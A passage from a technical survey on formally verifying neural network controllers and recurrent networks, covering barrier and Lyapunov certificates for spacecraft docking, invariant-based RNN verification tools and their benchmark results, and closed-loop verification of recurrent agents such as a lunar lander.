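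Their alternative compares the network's outputs for two related inputs. If the measured packet loss rises, for example, a congestion controller should not send faster. For a network N, this means that

N(x + s) − N(x) ≤ d

for every input x in the operating range and every small increase s in the measured loss, where d is a tolerance. Robustness has a similar form: a small error in any of the measurements may change the output by at most d. Nobody has to say what the right output is, which suits reinforcement learning, where the best action is usually unknown.

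Like k-induction with k = 2, this puts two copies of the network into one query, but the copies receive two versions of the same moment instead of consecutive windows. Zangooei and colleagues can therefore cover a much wider range of conditions, and they report counterexamples that would have been hard to find by choosing individual points. Neither robustness nor monotonicity shows that Aurora ever lowers its rate, because a controller that never changes its rate satisfies both.

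## Learned certificates for spacecraft docking

A spacecraft docking with another must not arrive too fast. Its arrival speed depends on how its thrusters change its motion over many steps, so a proof needs an inductive invariant, a set of states whose shape is hard to guess. Researchers therefore train a neural network to describe the set, and call the network a certificate once a verifier has confirmed it.

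### An invariant written as a function

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every successor x′ of x.

Let I be the set of states where B is at most zero. I contains the initial states by the first condition and no unsafe states by the second. The third condition is the induction step, so I is an inductive invariant. Conversely, any inductive invariant inside the safe set gives a barrier function that is −1 inside the invariant and 1 outside it. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) calls a barrier certificate a "functional inductive invariant".

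In the earlier recurrent example, the barrier function B(x, h) = max(x, h) − 1 bounds the environment x and the memory h together.

The advantage of using a function B is that it can be a neural network, so the boundary where B = 0 can be curved and gradient descent can adjust it. Barrier functions, like ordinary induction, can also be extended to several steps. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) defines K-inductive barrier functions, where K = 1 is the ordinary kind, and gives a theorem that a system is robustly safe exactly when a K-inductive barrier function exists.

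### Proving arrival as well as safety

A spacecraft that hovers forever can satisfy a barrier function. To prove arrival, control engineers use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and falls along every run, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas in one function V with these conditions, where α > β and ε > 0:

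- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.
- If x is outside the goal and V(x) ≤ β, then V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε.

A run starts with V at β or below, and V falls by at least ε at every step until the run reaches the goal, so V never rises to α. If m is the lowest value V can take, the run must reach the goal within (β − m)/ε steps.

That deadline can be very loose. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, so if m were 0, the deadline would be ten million steps. In their simulations, controllers of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps. The margin ε is also about the size of the rounding error in a 32-bit floating-point number near 1, so a proof in exact arithmetic may not hold for a network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

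*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a stronger condition for docking, in which V shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, for example, V falls from 1 to 0.0001 in 88 steps. The search for a controller minimises the proven docking time, and a final check confirms it in exact arithmetic. The proof also shows that the spacecraft stays at the target, whereas the three conditions above stop applying on arrival. However, the paper's docking model puts no limit on thrust.

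### The docking task

In the task that Mandal and colleagues chose, a spacecraft called the deputy flies to another called the chief. Both move in one plane. The state consists of the deputy's position (x, y) relative to the chief and its velocity, and it follows the equations

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/12,  ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/12.

The deputy has a mass of 12 kg, and each thrust force F lies between −1 and 1 newton. The terms with n = 0.001027 come from the orbit. Within about ten metres of the chief, full thrust is more than 150 times as strong as these terms, so the deputy moves almost as if only its thrusters acted on it.

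The goal is a square 0.7 metres wide, centred on the chief. The safety property is a speed limit of 0.2 + 2 × n × d metres per second, where n is the chief's orbital rate in radians per second and d is the distance to the chief in metres. At ten metres, the limit is 0.22 m/s, and three seconds of full thrust from rest would exceed it. Calculating speed and distance involves square roots, which the verifier Marabou can't handle. Mandal and colleagues therefore approximate the circles that speed and distance define with polygons, chosen so that any error treats a safe state as unsafe. With the 400 directions they used in related experiments, the approximation error is about 0.003%.

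Reinforcement learning trained the deputy spacecraft to dock more reliably than to obey the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, controllers with two layers of 16 units always docked but were safe in only 30% of runs. Those with 32 units per layer were safe in 5% of runs, and those with 64 were safe in all of them. Unrolling was also unpromising because a typical run would need at least 50 copies of the network.

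### A verifier in the training loop

Mandal and colleagues train the controller and the certificate together:

1. Train a controller by reinforcement learning.
2. Sample states, and adjust both networks until no sampled state violates a condition.
3. Ask Marabou whether any state at all violates one.
4. If so, add states near that counterexample to the training set and return to step 2. If not, the proof is complete.

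For the decrease condition, the training loss at a state is ReLU(V(x′) − V(x) + margin), which is zero when V falls by at least the margin. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by changing V or the controller. The controller has two layers of 20 units, and the certificate has two layers of 30. The decrease check uses one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, for x and x′, so it contains 160 ReLU units from these networks regardless of how long the flight lasts.

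Mandal and colleagues' main improvement is a filter that fixes V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so the network has to learn V only elsewhere. The verifier still has to confirm that no step from a state with V ≤ 1 enters the unsafe region. They ran the loop five times for each start region, with a limit of 12 hours. The deputy starts at rest with x and y both in the given range.

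| Start range (m) | Proved without filter | Proved with filter | Average time with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 h |
| −2 to 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 h |
| −3 to 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| −4 to 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| −5 to 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |

Certificates can be chained to cover larger regions. Once one controller has a proof for starts within 3 metres, the next only has to bring the deputy from within 5 metres to a state that the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. A chain of five covers starts up to 11 metres away along each axis and took 5.7 hours to produce, counting only the fastest of the five attempts at each stage. Three of the attempts at the 3-metre stage failed. The combined controller also needs a small memory to track which of the five networks is active.

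These proofs cover whole flights, whereas no tool in the 2026 competition could verify or falsify 40 seconds of a docking benchmark with the same physics. But Mandal and colleagues trained small controllers specifically for these proofs. In the original task, the spacecraft can start up to 150 metres from the chief, and the certified square covers 0.7% of that area.

Running a complete verifier in every round takes a lot of computation. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* by using gradient descent to look for counterexamples during training and running the verifier α,β-CROWN only afterwards. Song and colleagues later did the same in their search for invariant sets.

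### Where the conditions have to hold

Verifiers check a certificate over a limited region, so the check proves safety only if no run from a starting state leaves that region. Suppose a car moves one metre forward at each step. For the first ten metres, its sideways distance y from the middle of the road halves at each step, but after that a fault adds 1 to y at each step. The car is safe while |y| ≤ 1. The candidate certificate B = |y| − 1 meets all three conditions on the first nine metres, the only stretch we check. But a car that starts in the middle of the road leaves that stretch at step 10 and is unsafe by step 12, when y = 2.

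To rule this out, the induction step must also require the successor to stay in the region D:

(x ∈ D ∧ B(x) ≤ 0) ⇒ (x′ ∈ D ∧ B(x′) ≤ 0).

The inductive invariant is then the part of D where B is at most zero. This condition fails for the car near the end of the checked stretch. The docking proofs treat every position more than a metre outside the start square as unsafe, so a run that left the region would violate the certificate.

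Checking too large a region causes the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues describe earlier methods that required V to fall everywhere in a box and then took the largest set V < ρ that fitted inside. This is too strict, because V doesn't have to fall at states outside the final set. It can also be unsound, because a single step can leave the box and land where V is low again. Their condition requires that at every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box.

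In one example, each step multiplies both coordinates by 0.9, V is x² + y², and both coordinates of the box run from −1 to 1. The whole box is invariant, but the older method finds only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. For a drone with a six-dimensional state, gradient descent always found counterexamples to the older condition, while the new condition led to a proof in 1.1 hours.

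*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, extends the check to disturbances such as wind by treating them as extra inputs with fixed limits. V may then rise a little, as long as the state can't leave the set. If V would shrink by 10% at each step without a disturbance, and a disturbance can add at most 0.05, the set V ≤ 0.5 is invariant, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5.

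### Training designed for verification

Much the same team (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) also tried k-induction on the docking task in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. They wanted to show that from any state, after some number k of steps, either |x| + |y| or |ẋ| + |ẏ| has fallen by at least ε. The second sum measures speed and can't fall forever, so the deputy must eventually move closer to the chief.

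The original controller had two layers of 256 units, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one, the deputy started almost at rest about 0.7 metres from the chief, flew steadily away and turned round only after many steps. The team used this as a reason to change the training:

- The deputy starts within 5 metres instead of 150, and has to come within 0.25 metres of the chief instead of 0.5.
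- The network no longer receives its total speed or the speed limit as inputs.
- The reward measures progress by |x| + |y|, the same distance that the proof uses.
- Each layer has 20 ReLU units instead of 256 tanh units.

Here k-induction was a test between rounds of design. People studied the counterexamples and changed the training by hand, whereas the certificate loop feeds counterexamples back into training automatically.

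The retrained controller flew almost straight to the chief from the same start. The team divided the state space into 71 subregions, and the property held in all of them, with k between 1 and 12 (median 3). Half the checks took under two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and subregions near the chief were the hardest to check.

This still doesn't prove docking, because it shows only that the deputy gets closer at some point, not that it keeps getting closer. The team left proving that to future work. The checks cover positions up to 25 metres along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. The argument holds only if every run stays within those limits, and the paper reports no check that they do. The property is also false when the deputy is at rest at the chief's position, since neither sum can fall below zero. The 71 subregions therefore can't include that state, although the published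 limits do.

Reachability analysis did worse. The team divided the state space into cells and built a graph with an arrow wherever one cell could lead to another. A graph with no cycles and no path out of the divided region would have proved arrival, but cycles remained even with smaller cells, mostly at speeds near zero. These cycles don't prove that the deputy can loop forever, because the run that enters a cell may differ from the run that leaves it.

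### Controllers that estimate the state

The docking controllers receive the spacecraft's exact position and velocity. A real spacecraft has to estimate these from its sensors, usually with an observer, a program that updates its estimate after each measurement. The estimate is a form of memory, so it belongs in the state of the transition system. The 2026 review *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* likewise states that certificates must cover the controller's internal state as well as the quantities it regulates.

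Yang and colleagues train an observer, a controller and a certificate together. The certificate depends on the true state and on the estimation error, so the certified set limits how wrong the estimate may be in each state. For a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle, verification took 94 seconds. For a drone whose controller receives only six distance readings from a laser sensor, the combined state has eight dimensions and verification took 8.9 hours. The proofs allow for uncertainty only in the initial state and initial estimate, so they don't cover sensor noise.

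*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) instead trains the observer separately, with a guaranteed bound on its error. A controller whose certificate tolerates errors of that size can then use the estimates safely. This keeps each proof smaller, but the observer's error may be too large during the first few steps. If the certificate tolerates an error of 0.1 and the observer starts with an error of 1 that halves at each step, the certificate doesn't apply until the fourth step. According to the 2026 review, such early errors can invalidate a certificate designed for exact measurements, especially with controllers meant to reach the target by a fixed deadline.

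For recurrent controllers, *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) outlines a way to train with a certificate that covers the plant and the hidden state together. The proof replaces each activation function with bounds on its output. For example, the output of a ReLU unit always lies between zero and its input. The conditions then become linear matrix inequalities, which a solver can handle without dividing the hidden state's range into boxes. However, the proof must hold for every function within those bounds, so it may fail even for a stable network.

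### Objections and replies

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their systems are still of moderate size, with at most eight dimensions. Chaining certificates, as in the docking task, covers more starting positions but doesn't extend the method to systems with more dimensions. For systems made of many connected parts, *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives each part its own certificate, which depends on the part's neighbours. This approach helps with a single controller that has a large hidden state only if that state also splits into weakly connected parts.

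A certificate also depends on the plant, the physical system that the network controls. The docking proofs assume a mass of 12 kg, but a spacecraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. One option is to check whether the old certificate holds for the new mass before retraining anything, and another is to build the uncertainty into the proof. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train controllers and certificates that allow for disturbances and an uncertain plant. Their certified regions were up to 78 times as large as those from a method based on linear matrix inequalities. A plant that changes by more than the assumed amount still needs a new proof.

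The hardest objection to answer is that failed training does not show whether the controller is safe. Three of the five attempts at the 3-metre start region ran out of time without producing either a proof or an unsafe flight. A counterexample from the loop rules out only the current certificate. Repeated attempts and filters make success more likely, and a bounded search or simulation can look for a real violation at the same time, but all of these may fail.

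The docking loop, like other methods that train the controller and the invariant together, can't be used to assess a finished controller. *LLM2Cert* (2026) keeps the controller fixed. A language model proposes the certificate, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean tests it. If every proposal fails, the controller's safety remains unknown.

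## Invariants instead of unrolling for recurrent networks on their own

A recurrent network's memory is easier to analyse when the network doesn't control anything. A speaker recogniser, for example, takes a sequence of sounds and identifies the person talking, and its answer doesn't affect the next sound. The environment is then just a range of permitted inputs, so a proof only has to cover how the hidden state changes from step to step.

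A simple recurrent layer computes

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the hidden state, W and U are matrices of weights, and b is a vector of constants. The memory starts at zero. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a layer with a single memory unit as their smallest example:

hₜ = max(0, hₜ₋₁ + xₜ).

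The output is hₜ itself. For the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, it is 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

### Unrolling and its cost

Unrolling removes the memory by writing out one copy of the layer for each step. Three steps of the example become

h₁ = max(0, x₁),  h₂ = max(0, h₁ + x₂),  h₃ = max(0, h₂ + x₃).

This is a feed-forward network with three inputs, three layers and three ReLU units, and its output is identical to the original's. Any verifier for feed-forward networks can analyse it.

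Unrolling a layer with n memory units over T steps produces nT ReLU units, so eight memory units become 160 ReLU units over 20 steps and 1,440 over 180. If the property concerns the output at every step, the unrolled network also needs a copy of all later layers for each step. Unrolled networks soon become too large for exact solvers, and speech systems can read hundreds of steps.

### Bounding the memory as a function of time

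Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3, and we want to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. Jacoby and colleagues do this without copying the network. Let m be the value in memory at the start of step t, so m = 0 when t = 1.

1. Guess a bound that depends on time, such as 0 ≤ m ≤ 3(t − 1).
2. Check it by induction. It holds at t = 1. If it holds at step t, the new value max(0, m + x) is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1.
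3. Turn the memory into an ordinary input and ask a network verifier whether any permitted t, m and x give an output of 16 or more. The largest possible output is 12 + 3 = 15, so the property holds.

Both checks use one copy of the network, whatever the sequence length. Each state of the transition system is a pair (m, t), and the bound is an inductive invariant over these states. The invariant holds for sequences of any length, but the property does not, because six inputs of 3 bring the output to 18.

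The tool finds a coefficient such as 3 by binary search over bounds of the form m ≤ α(t − 1). If the induction check fails, α is too small, and if it succeeds but the property check fails, α is too large. In this example, the induction check succeeds when α ≥ 3 and the property check succeeds when α < 3.25. A search between 0 and 10 would try 5, 2.5 and 3.75 before succeeding with 3.125.

When several memory units feed each other, changing one bound can invalidate another. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a MILP solver to choose all the bounds for a layer together. The MILP has to cover every time step, but only for one layer, and solving it was never the slowest part of their experiments.

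### The speaker-recognition experiment

Their tool, RnnVerify, uses Marabou for its checks. They tested it on robustness, which means that no small change to an input changes the network's answer. Each network takes 40 numbers per step and classifies the input as one of 20 speakers. It has one or two recurrent layers with two to eight memory units each, followed by five memoryless layers of 32 ReLU units.

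The 25 test sequences were much simpler than speech. Each consisted of the same 40 random numbers repeated at every step, and an attacker could change each number by up to 0.01 at each step.

RnnVerify and RNSVerify, an unrolling tool from 2019, both answered every query of up to 20 steps on a network small enough for RNSVerify. At 180 steps, RnnVerify answered in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had no answer after 24 hours.

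Jacoby and colleagues then ran RnnVerify on six larger networks at every length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries. It proved 1,919 of them (67%) and left the other 931 undecided. The median query took 5.4 seconds and the slowest took 95 minutes.

The success rate depended heavily on the number of memory units. RnnVerify proved all 950 queries for the two networks with two units per layer, but only 64 of 475 for the network with eight units in one layer. For that network, it succeeded on all 25 inputs at two steps, on five at three steps, and on two at each greater length tested.

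Even the successful queries do not prove full robustness. Each checks only whether the speaker with the second-highest score can overtake the leader, so it would miss a change that moves a lower-ranked speaker to the top.

### How a loose bound hides a true property

The bounds in RnnVerify grow in a straight line, but a network's memory often levels off. Suppose the layer in the example forgets half of its memory at each step:

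hₜ = max(0, 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ).

With inputs between −3 and 3, the output never reaches 6, so the property "the output is at most 7" always holds. But the first step can bring the memory m to 3, so a bound of the form α(t − 1) needs α ≥ 3. Even with α = 3, the bound at step 4 allows m = 9 and an output of 0.5 × 9 + 3 = 7.5, so the proof fails. The constant bound m ≤ 6 would prove the property for all time, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6.

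Jacoby and colleagues give the same reason for their weaker results on long sequences. Their method also works with other kinds of bounds, but they used linear ones because most network verifiers accept linear conditions.

Connections between memory units make the problem worse. Take two units p and q, adapted from one of their examples:

p′ = max(0, p + q − x),  q′ = max(0, q − p + x).

The bound q ≤ 3(t − 1) is inductive because p is never negative. But under this bound p can grow by up to 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t in step t, so a straight-line bound on p needs a slope of at least 3t. Covering the memory up to the start of step 20 requires a slope of 57. That bound allows p = 57 after a single step, although the true maximum is 3.

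Separate bounds also discard relations between units, as boxes do. In this example, p and q can't both rise by their maximum in the same step, because a high x pushes q up and p down.

### Invariant polytopes for a decision-making network

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) uses sets that keep the relations between units. It studies a network trained on a neuroscience experiment in which a person or animal watches randomly moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right on average. Neuroscientists compare such networks with brain recordings, so they want to know how the networks reach their decisions.

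The network has seven hidden units and runs for 110 steps. The first ten steps have constant inputs, so their result can be computed in advance. For the next 50 steps, the network receives noisy evidence, with positive and negative numbers standing for opposite directions. In the last 50 steps, it must answer +1 or −1. Unrolling the last 100 steps would give 700 ReLU units.

The method represents the possible hidden states as polytopes, flat-faced sets like those used for cruise control. At each step, ReLU units can split one polytope into several, so their number may explode. To stop this, the method tries to turn a polytope P into an inductive invariant:

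1. Compute every state that one step can reach from P under the inputs allowed in the current phase.
2. If all of these states lie in P, then P is an inductive invariant and needs no further propagation.
3. Otherwise, push the faces of P outwards until it contains them, and repeat.
4. If P grows into the unsafe region, give up on it, take one exact step and try again from there.

Such an invariant holds however long the phase lasts and, unlike the straight-line bounds, doesn't depend on time. Each phase needs its own invariant because the inputs differ between phases.

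The main property requires the network to give the right answer whenever all 50 pieces of evidence lie in a given range on one side of zero. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each. The property held for 27 and failed for the three ranges with the weakest positive evidence. The table shows how many ranges each method settled, either by proving the property or by disproving it. NNV is the star-set tool from the maze comparison.

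| Ranges | Invariants | NNV, exact | NNV, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 easy | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 hard, positive | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 hard, negative | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All 30 | 27 | 19 | 25 |

The two kinds of hard range are difficult for different reasons. With positive evidence, the number of polytopes grows very quickly, and invariants help by ending the propagation early. With negative evidence, the polytopes become too complicated, reaching about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. NNV, which uses star sets, doesn't store these faces explicitly and took only half a second per range.

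The proofs cover evidence that varies less than it did in training, where its standard deviation was 0.3. Even for the strongest evidence and the widest range around it, only about 0.3% of sequences that vary as much as in training would have all 50 values within the range.

A harder property requires the network to answer correctly even when one early piece of evidence points strongly the other way. On this property, the invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases, averaging 804 seconds per settled case, and exact NNV settled 29, averaging 30 seconds.

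Zhang and colleagues compute with rounded numbers, so their result is weaker than a proof in exact arithmetic, though they believe the rounding errors are insignificant. They also tried Spacer, a model checker that works backwards from violations using exact fractions. Spacer solved variants of the main property but took more than 20 hours.

### Star sets compared with both approaches

Tran, Choi and colleagues later adapted NNV to recurrent networks in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (2023). The tool does not need an unrolled network. At each step, it multiplies the star set for the old memory by W, adds the star set for the new input multiplied by U, and applies ReLU. The symbols for earlier inputs stay in the description, so the tool tracks how the memory units depend on those inputs.

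The exact version splits a star set in two at every undecided unit, which can produce up to 2ⁿᵀ sets for the memory. The approximate version keeps one set and encloses each undecided ReLU unit in a triangle. If the unit's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For x between −1 and 1, this allows an output of up to 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. A faster version also estimates l and u roughly instead of computing them with linear programs.

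On the small speaker network, the exact version was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps. Many inputs took less than 0.1 seconds, but one took 378 seconds. For that input, the number of star sets grew about 62% per step, from 3 at five steps to 4,181 at 20. At that rate, 180 steps would produce about 10³⁷ sets.

For the six larger networks, the table shows how many of the 25 inputs were proved robust at 20 steps and the average time in seconds.

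| Memory units by layer | RnnVerify | Star sets | Star sets, fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (5.0 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2 and 2 | 25 (8.3 s) | 9 (91.7 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |
| 4 | 12 (150.8 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 4 and 2 | 15 (14.1 s) | 18 (14.3 s) | 15 (0.33 s) |
| 4 and 4 | 8 (2.6 s) | 21 (509.0 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |
| 8 | 2 (14.4 s) | 17 (10.6 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

Star sets do much better on the network with eight units in one layer, where bounding each unit separately loses the most information. They are not faster on the network with two layers of four units.

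The tools also produced conflicting results. RnnVerify and RNSVerify had both found the small network robust for all 25 inputs, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. This may be partly because Tran and colleagues require the top label to stay the same, while the earlier queries covered only the runner-up.

However, Tran and colleagues also report that RnnVerify still declared all 25 inputs robust when they allowed changes of 1 instead of 0.01, so the tool or its queries may well contain an error. Running the counterexamples through the network would show whether the label changes and which speaker the network picks. Until someone does this, the total of 1,919 proofs is uncertain, and so is RnnVerify's lead on the smallest networks.

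### Gated units and recent tools

Practical recurrent networks often use LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which control their memory with gates. An LSTM unit stores a cell value c as well as its hidden value h:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ,  hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much the unit forgets, stores and outputs. The candidate value g lies between −1 and 1. All four depend on the current input and the previous hidden values.

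These formulas give some inductive bounds immediately. Every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, and a cell value that starts at zero can grow by at most 1 per step, so |cₜ| ≤ t. If we can prove that f never exceeds 0.9, then |c| ≤ 10 is inductive, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. But these bounds ignore how the gates and the memory vary together. Both RnnVerify and the star-set method left LSTMs to future work.

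The unit is difficult to verify because it multiplies two changing quantities, each a curved function of its inputs. MILP can encode a ReLU unit exactly, but not such a product, so verifiers enclose the product between two planes. Prover, a 2021 tool, chooses each plane separately by minimising its distance from the curved surface at sample points, then shifts the plane if it cuts through the surface elsewhere.

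Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose both planes together. Their tool, DeepPrism, makes the solid between them small in volume and surface area. The volume is the area of the base times the height at its centre, so a linear program can minimise it. They report that DeepPrism proves robustness in more cases than earlier tools on image, speech and sentiment classification.

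Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce the error for networks with ReLU or tanh units by splitting units whose input may be positive or negative and analysing the two cases separately. Their method ranks the units by estimated influence on the answer and splits the chosen ones in time order, because an error at an early step affects every later one.

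In one example, the correct label scores at least 0.18 and a rival may score up to 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting one unit at the first step creates two cases. The correct label scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in one case, and the bounds are 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds. Splitting k units can create 2ᵏ cases, so the method limits the number of splits. In tests on images and pen strokes, it certified more inputs than bound propagation alone, but took longer.

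Exact methods still work only for small networks, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025). An older alternative, described in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020), is to learn a finite automaton that imitates the network and apply model checking to the automaton instead. A proof about the automaton holds for the network only if the two agree on every sequence the property covers.

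### Why the proofs don't cover controllers

Most of these results concern small changes to a sequence of fixed length, where the next input stays within the permitted range whatever the network outputs. A controller's actions affect what it observes next, so the range of its inputs must also be proved.

The example with one memory unit shows what can go wrong. The proof that its output stays below 16 for five steps assumes inputs between −3 and 3. Suppose the output now feeds back into the input:

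xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5hₜ.

If x₁ = 1, the next inputs are 1.5, 2.75, 5.4 and 10.7. The fourth input is outside the assumed range, and the fifth output is 21.3. The original proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this system.

A bound on the memory that holds for all inputs in some range can still be useful in a closed loop, because it holds for any controller whose observations stay in that range, for instance because the sensor has a limited scale. But the bound is computed as if every observation in the range were possible at every step, and it leaves out the relation between the memory and the environment, which a safety proof may depend on.

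Robustness also doesn't guarantee that a controller is safe, just as it didn't guarantee that Aurora would ever lower its rate. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) instead computes reachable sets for the recurrent network and its environment together, but only for a fixed number of steps.

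## Recurrent agents in cart pole, pendulum and lunar lander

Researchers at Imperial College London, later joined by King's College London, have developed a series of methods for verifying a recurrent network together with its environment, and have tested them on small reinforcement-learning tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) unrolled the network and proved properties over a fixed number of steps. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) replaced unrolling with a step-by-step encoding and added a first procedure for verification over unbounded time. In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues extended the approach to several agents and a much wider range of properties.

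### Unrolling in a closed loop

Unrolling a recurrent network requires more copies of its recurrent layer in a closed loop than for the network on its own. A speaker recogniser that reads eight steps needs eight copies. An agent has to act at every step, and Akintunde and colleagues compute each action with a separate unrolled network that reads all the observations so far. The number of copies grows from one for the first action to eight for the eighth, which makes 36 in total. Their agent has 16 memory units, so eight steps require 576 unit copies.

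The unrolled networks also have to store later observations until the right layer uses them. One version multiplies every observation by the input weights at the start and stores the results. The other stores the raw observations and applies the weights when each one is used. With two inputs and 16 memory units, the first version stores 16 values for each waiting observation and the second stores two. At eight steps, the first version produced a MILP with 11,130 variables, which took between 240 and 693 seconds to solve. The second produced one with 4,970 variables, which took about 0.7 seconds.

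The published definitions of the unrolled network have a gap. They pass observations needed at later time steps through ReLU layers, which would change a negative speed to 0. The unrolled network matches the original only if these observations pass through unchanged.

The agent must keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a force of 1. The pendulum starts upright or leaning up to 2.8 degrees to the right, and may already be moving right. The property to verify is that after n steps it leans no more than a given angle to the left. For n = 3 and an angle of 2.57 degrees, the tool found a violation in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes left three times, and the pendulum ends up leaning 0.046 radians (2.6 degrees) to the left, still moving left at 0.472 radians per second.

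The tool found this violation, which exceeds the limit by only about 0.001 radians, in an approximate model of the pendulum. In the task's original equations, the same three pushes produce an angle of 0.0464 radians and an angular velocity of 0.473 radians per second. So the approximation didn't create the violation, provided the agent makes the same choices in both versions.

### Carrying the memory from step to step

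Hosseini and Lomuscio avoid the repeated copies by making the hidden state a variable of the MILP. The constraints for step t compute the new hidden state from the previous one and the current observation, so eight steps need eight copies of the network instead of 36. The method also handles networks with several recurrent layers and environments that allow several successors.

The number of yes-or-no variables still grows with every step, and a MILP solver may have to search through all their combinations. Hosseini and colleagues reduce this search by running bound propagation first. They illustrate both methods with a small recurrent network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

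y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁).

The output z is also the memory, and it starts at 0. The aim is to prove that z is at most 2 after two steps and after three steps.

Interval bounds put y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. Their difference could then be as large as 1, so z could grow by 1 at each step. The computed upper bound on z is 1, then 2, then 3. This proves the property at step 2 but not at step 3.

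The true value of z is always 0. The difference y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. Neither can be positive, so nothing ever adds to the memory. MILP finds this because it uses the same x₁ and x₂ for both units, while the interval calculation combines the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂, a combination that no input produces.

Linear bounds fall in between. The triangle that encloses an undecided ReLU unit gives y₁ ≤ 0.5(x₂ − x₁ + 1), so y₁ − y₂ is at most 0.5. The bound on z then grows by 0.5 per step, which is tight enough at step 3 but too loose at step 5. An inductive proof needs only one MILP check, which shows that if z is 0 before a step, it is 0 afterwards, so it stays at 0 forever.

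The example also shows why bound propagation can't report violations. At step 3, its range for z is 0 to 3, which includes values above the limit, but no run produces them. So when a computed range contains an unsafe value, the tool has to return "unknown" and leave the question to MILP.

Even loose bounds can make the MILP easier. Here, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the unit that computes y₂ is always on. The encoding can set y₂ = x₁ + x₂ and drop the unit's binary variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting and apply it to every unit the bounds show is always on or always off.

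### Lunar lander

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags in varying wind. The agent can fire one of three engines or none, and its network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property to verify is that the spacecraft tilts by less than a given angle after t steps. The table shows times in seconds for an angle of 6 degrees, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

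| Step | Unrolling | Step-by-step MILP | MILP with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | less than 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
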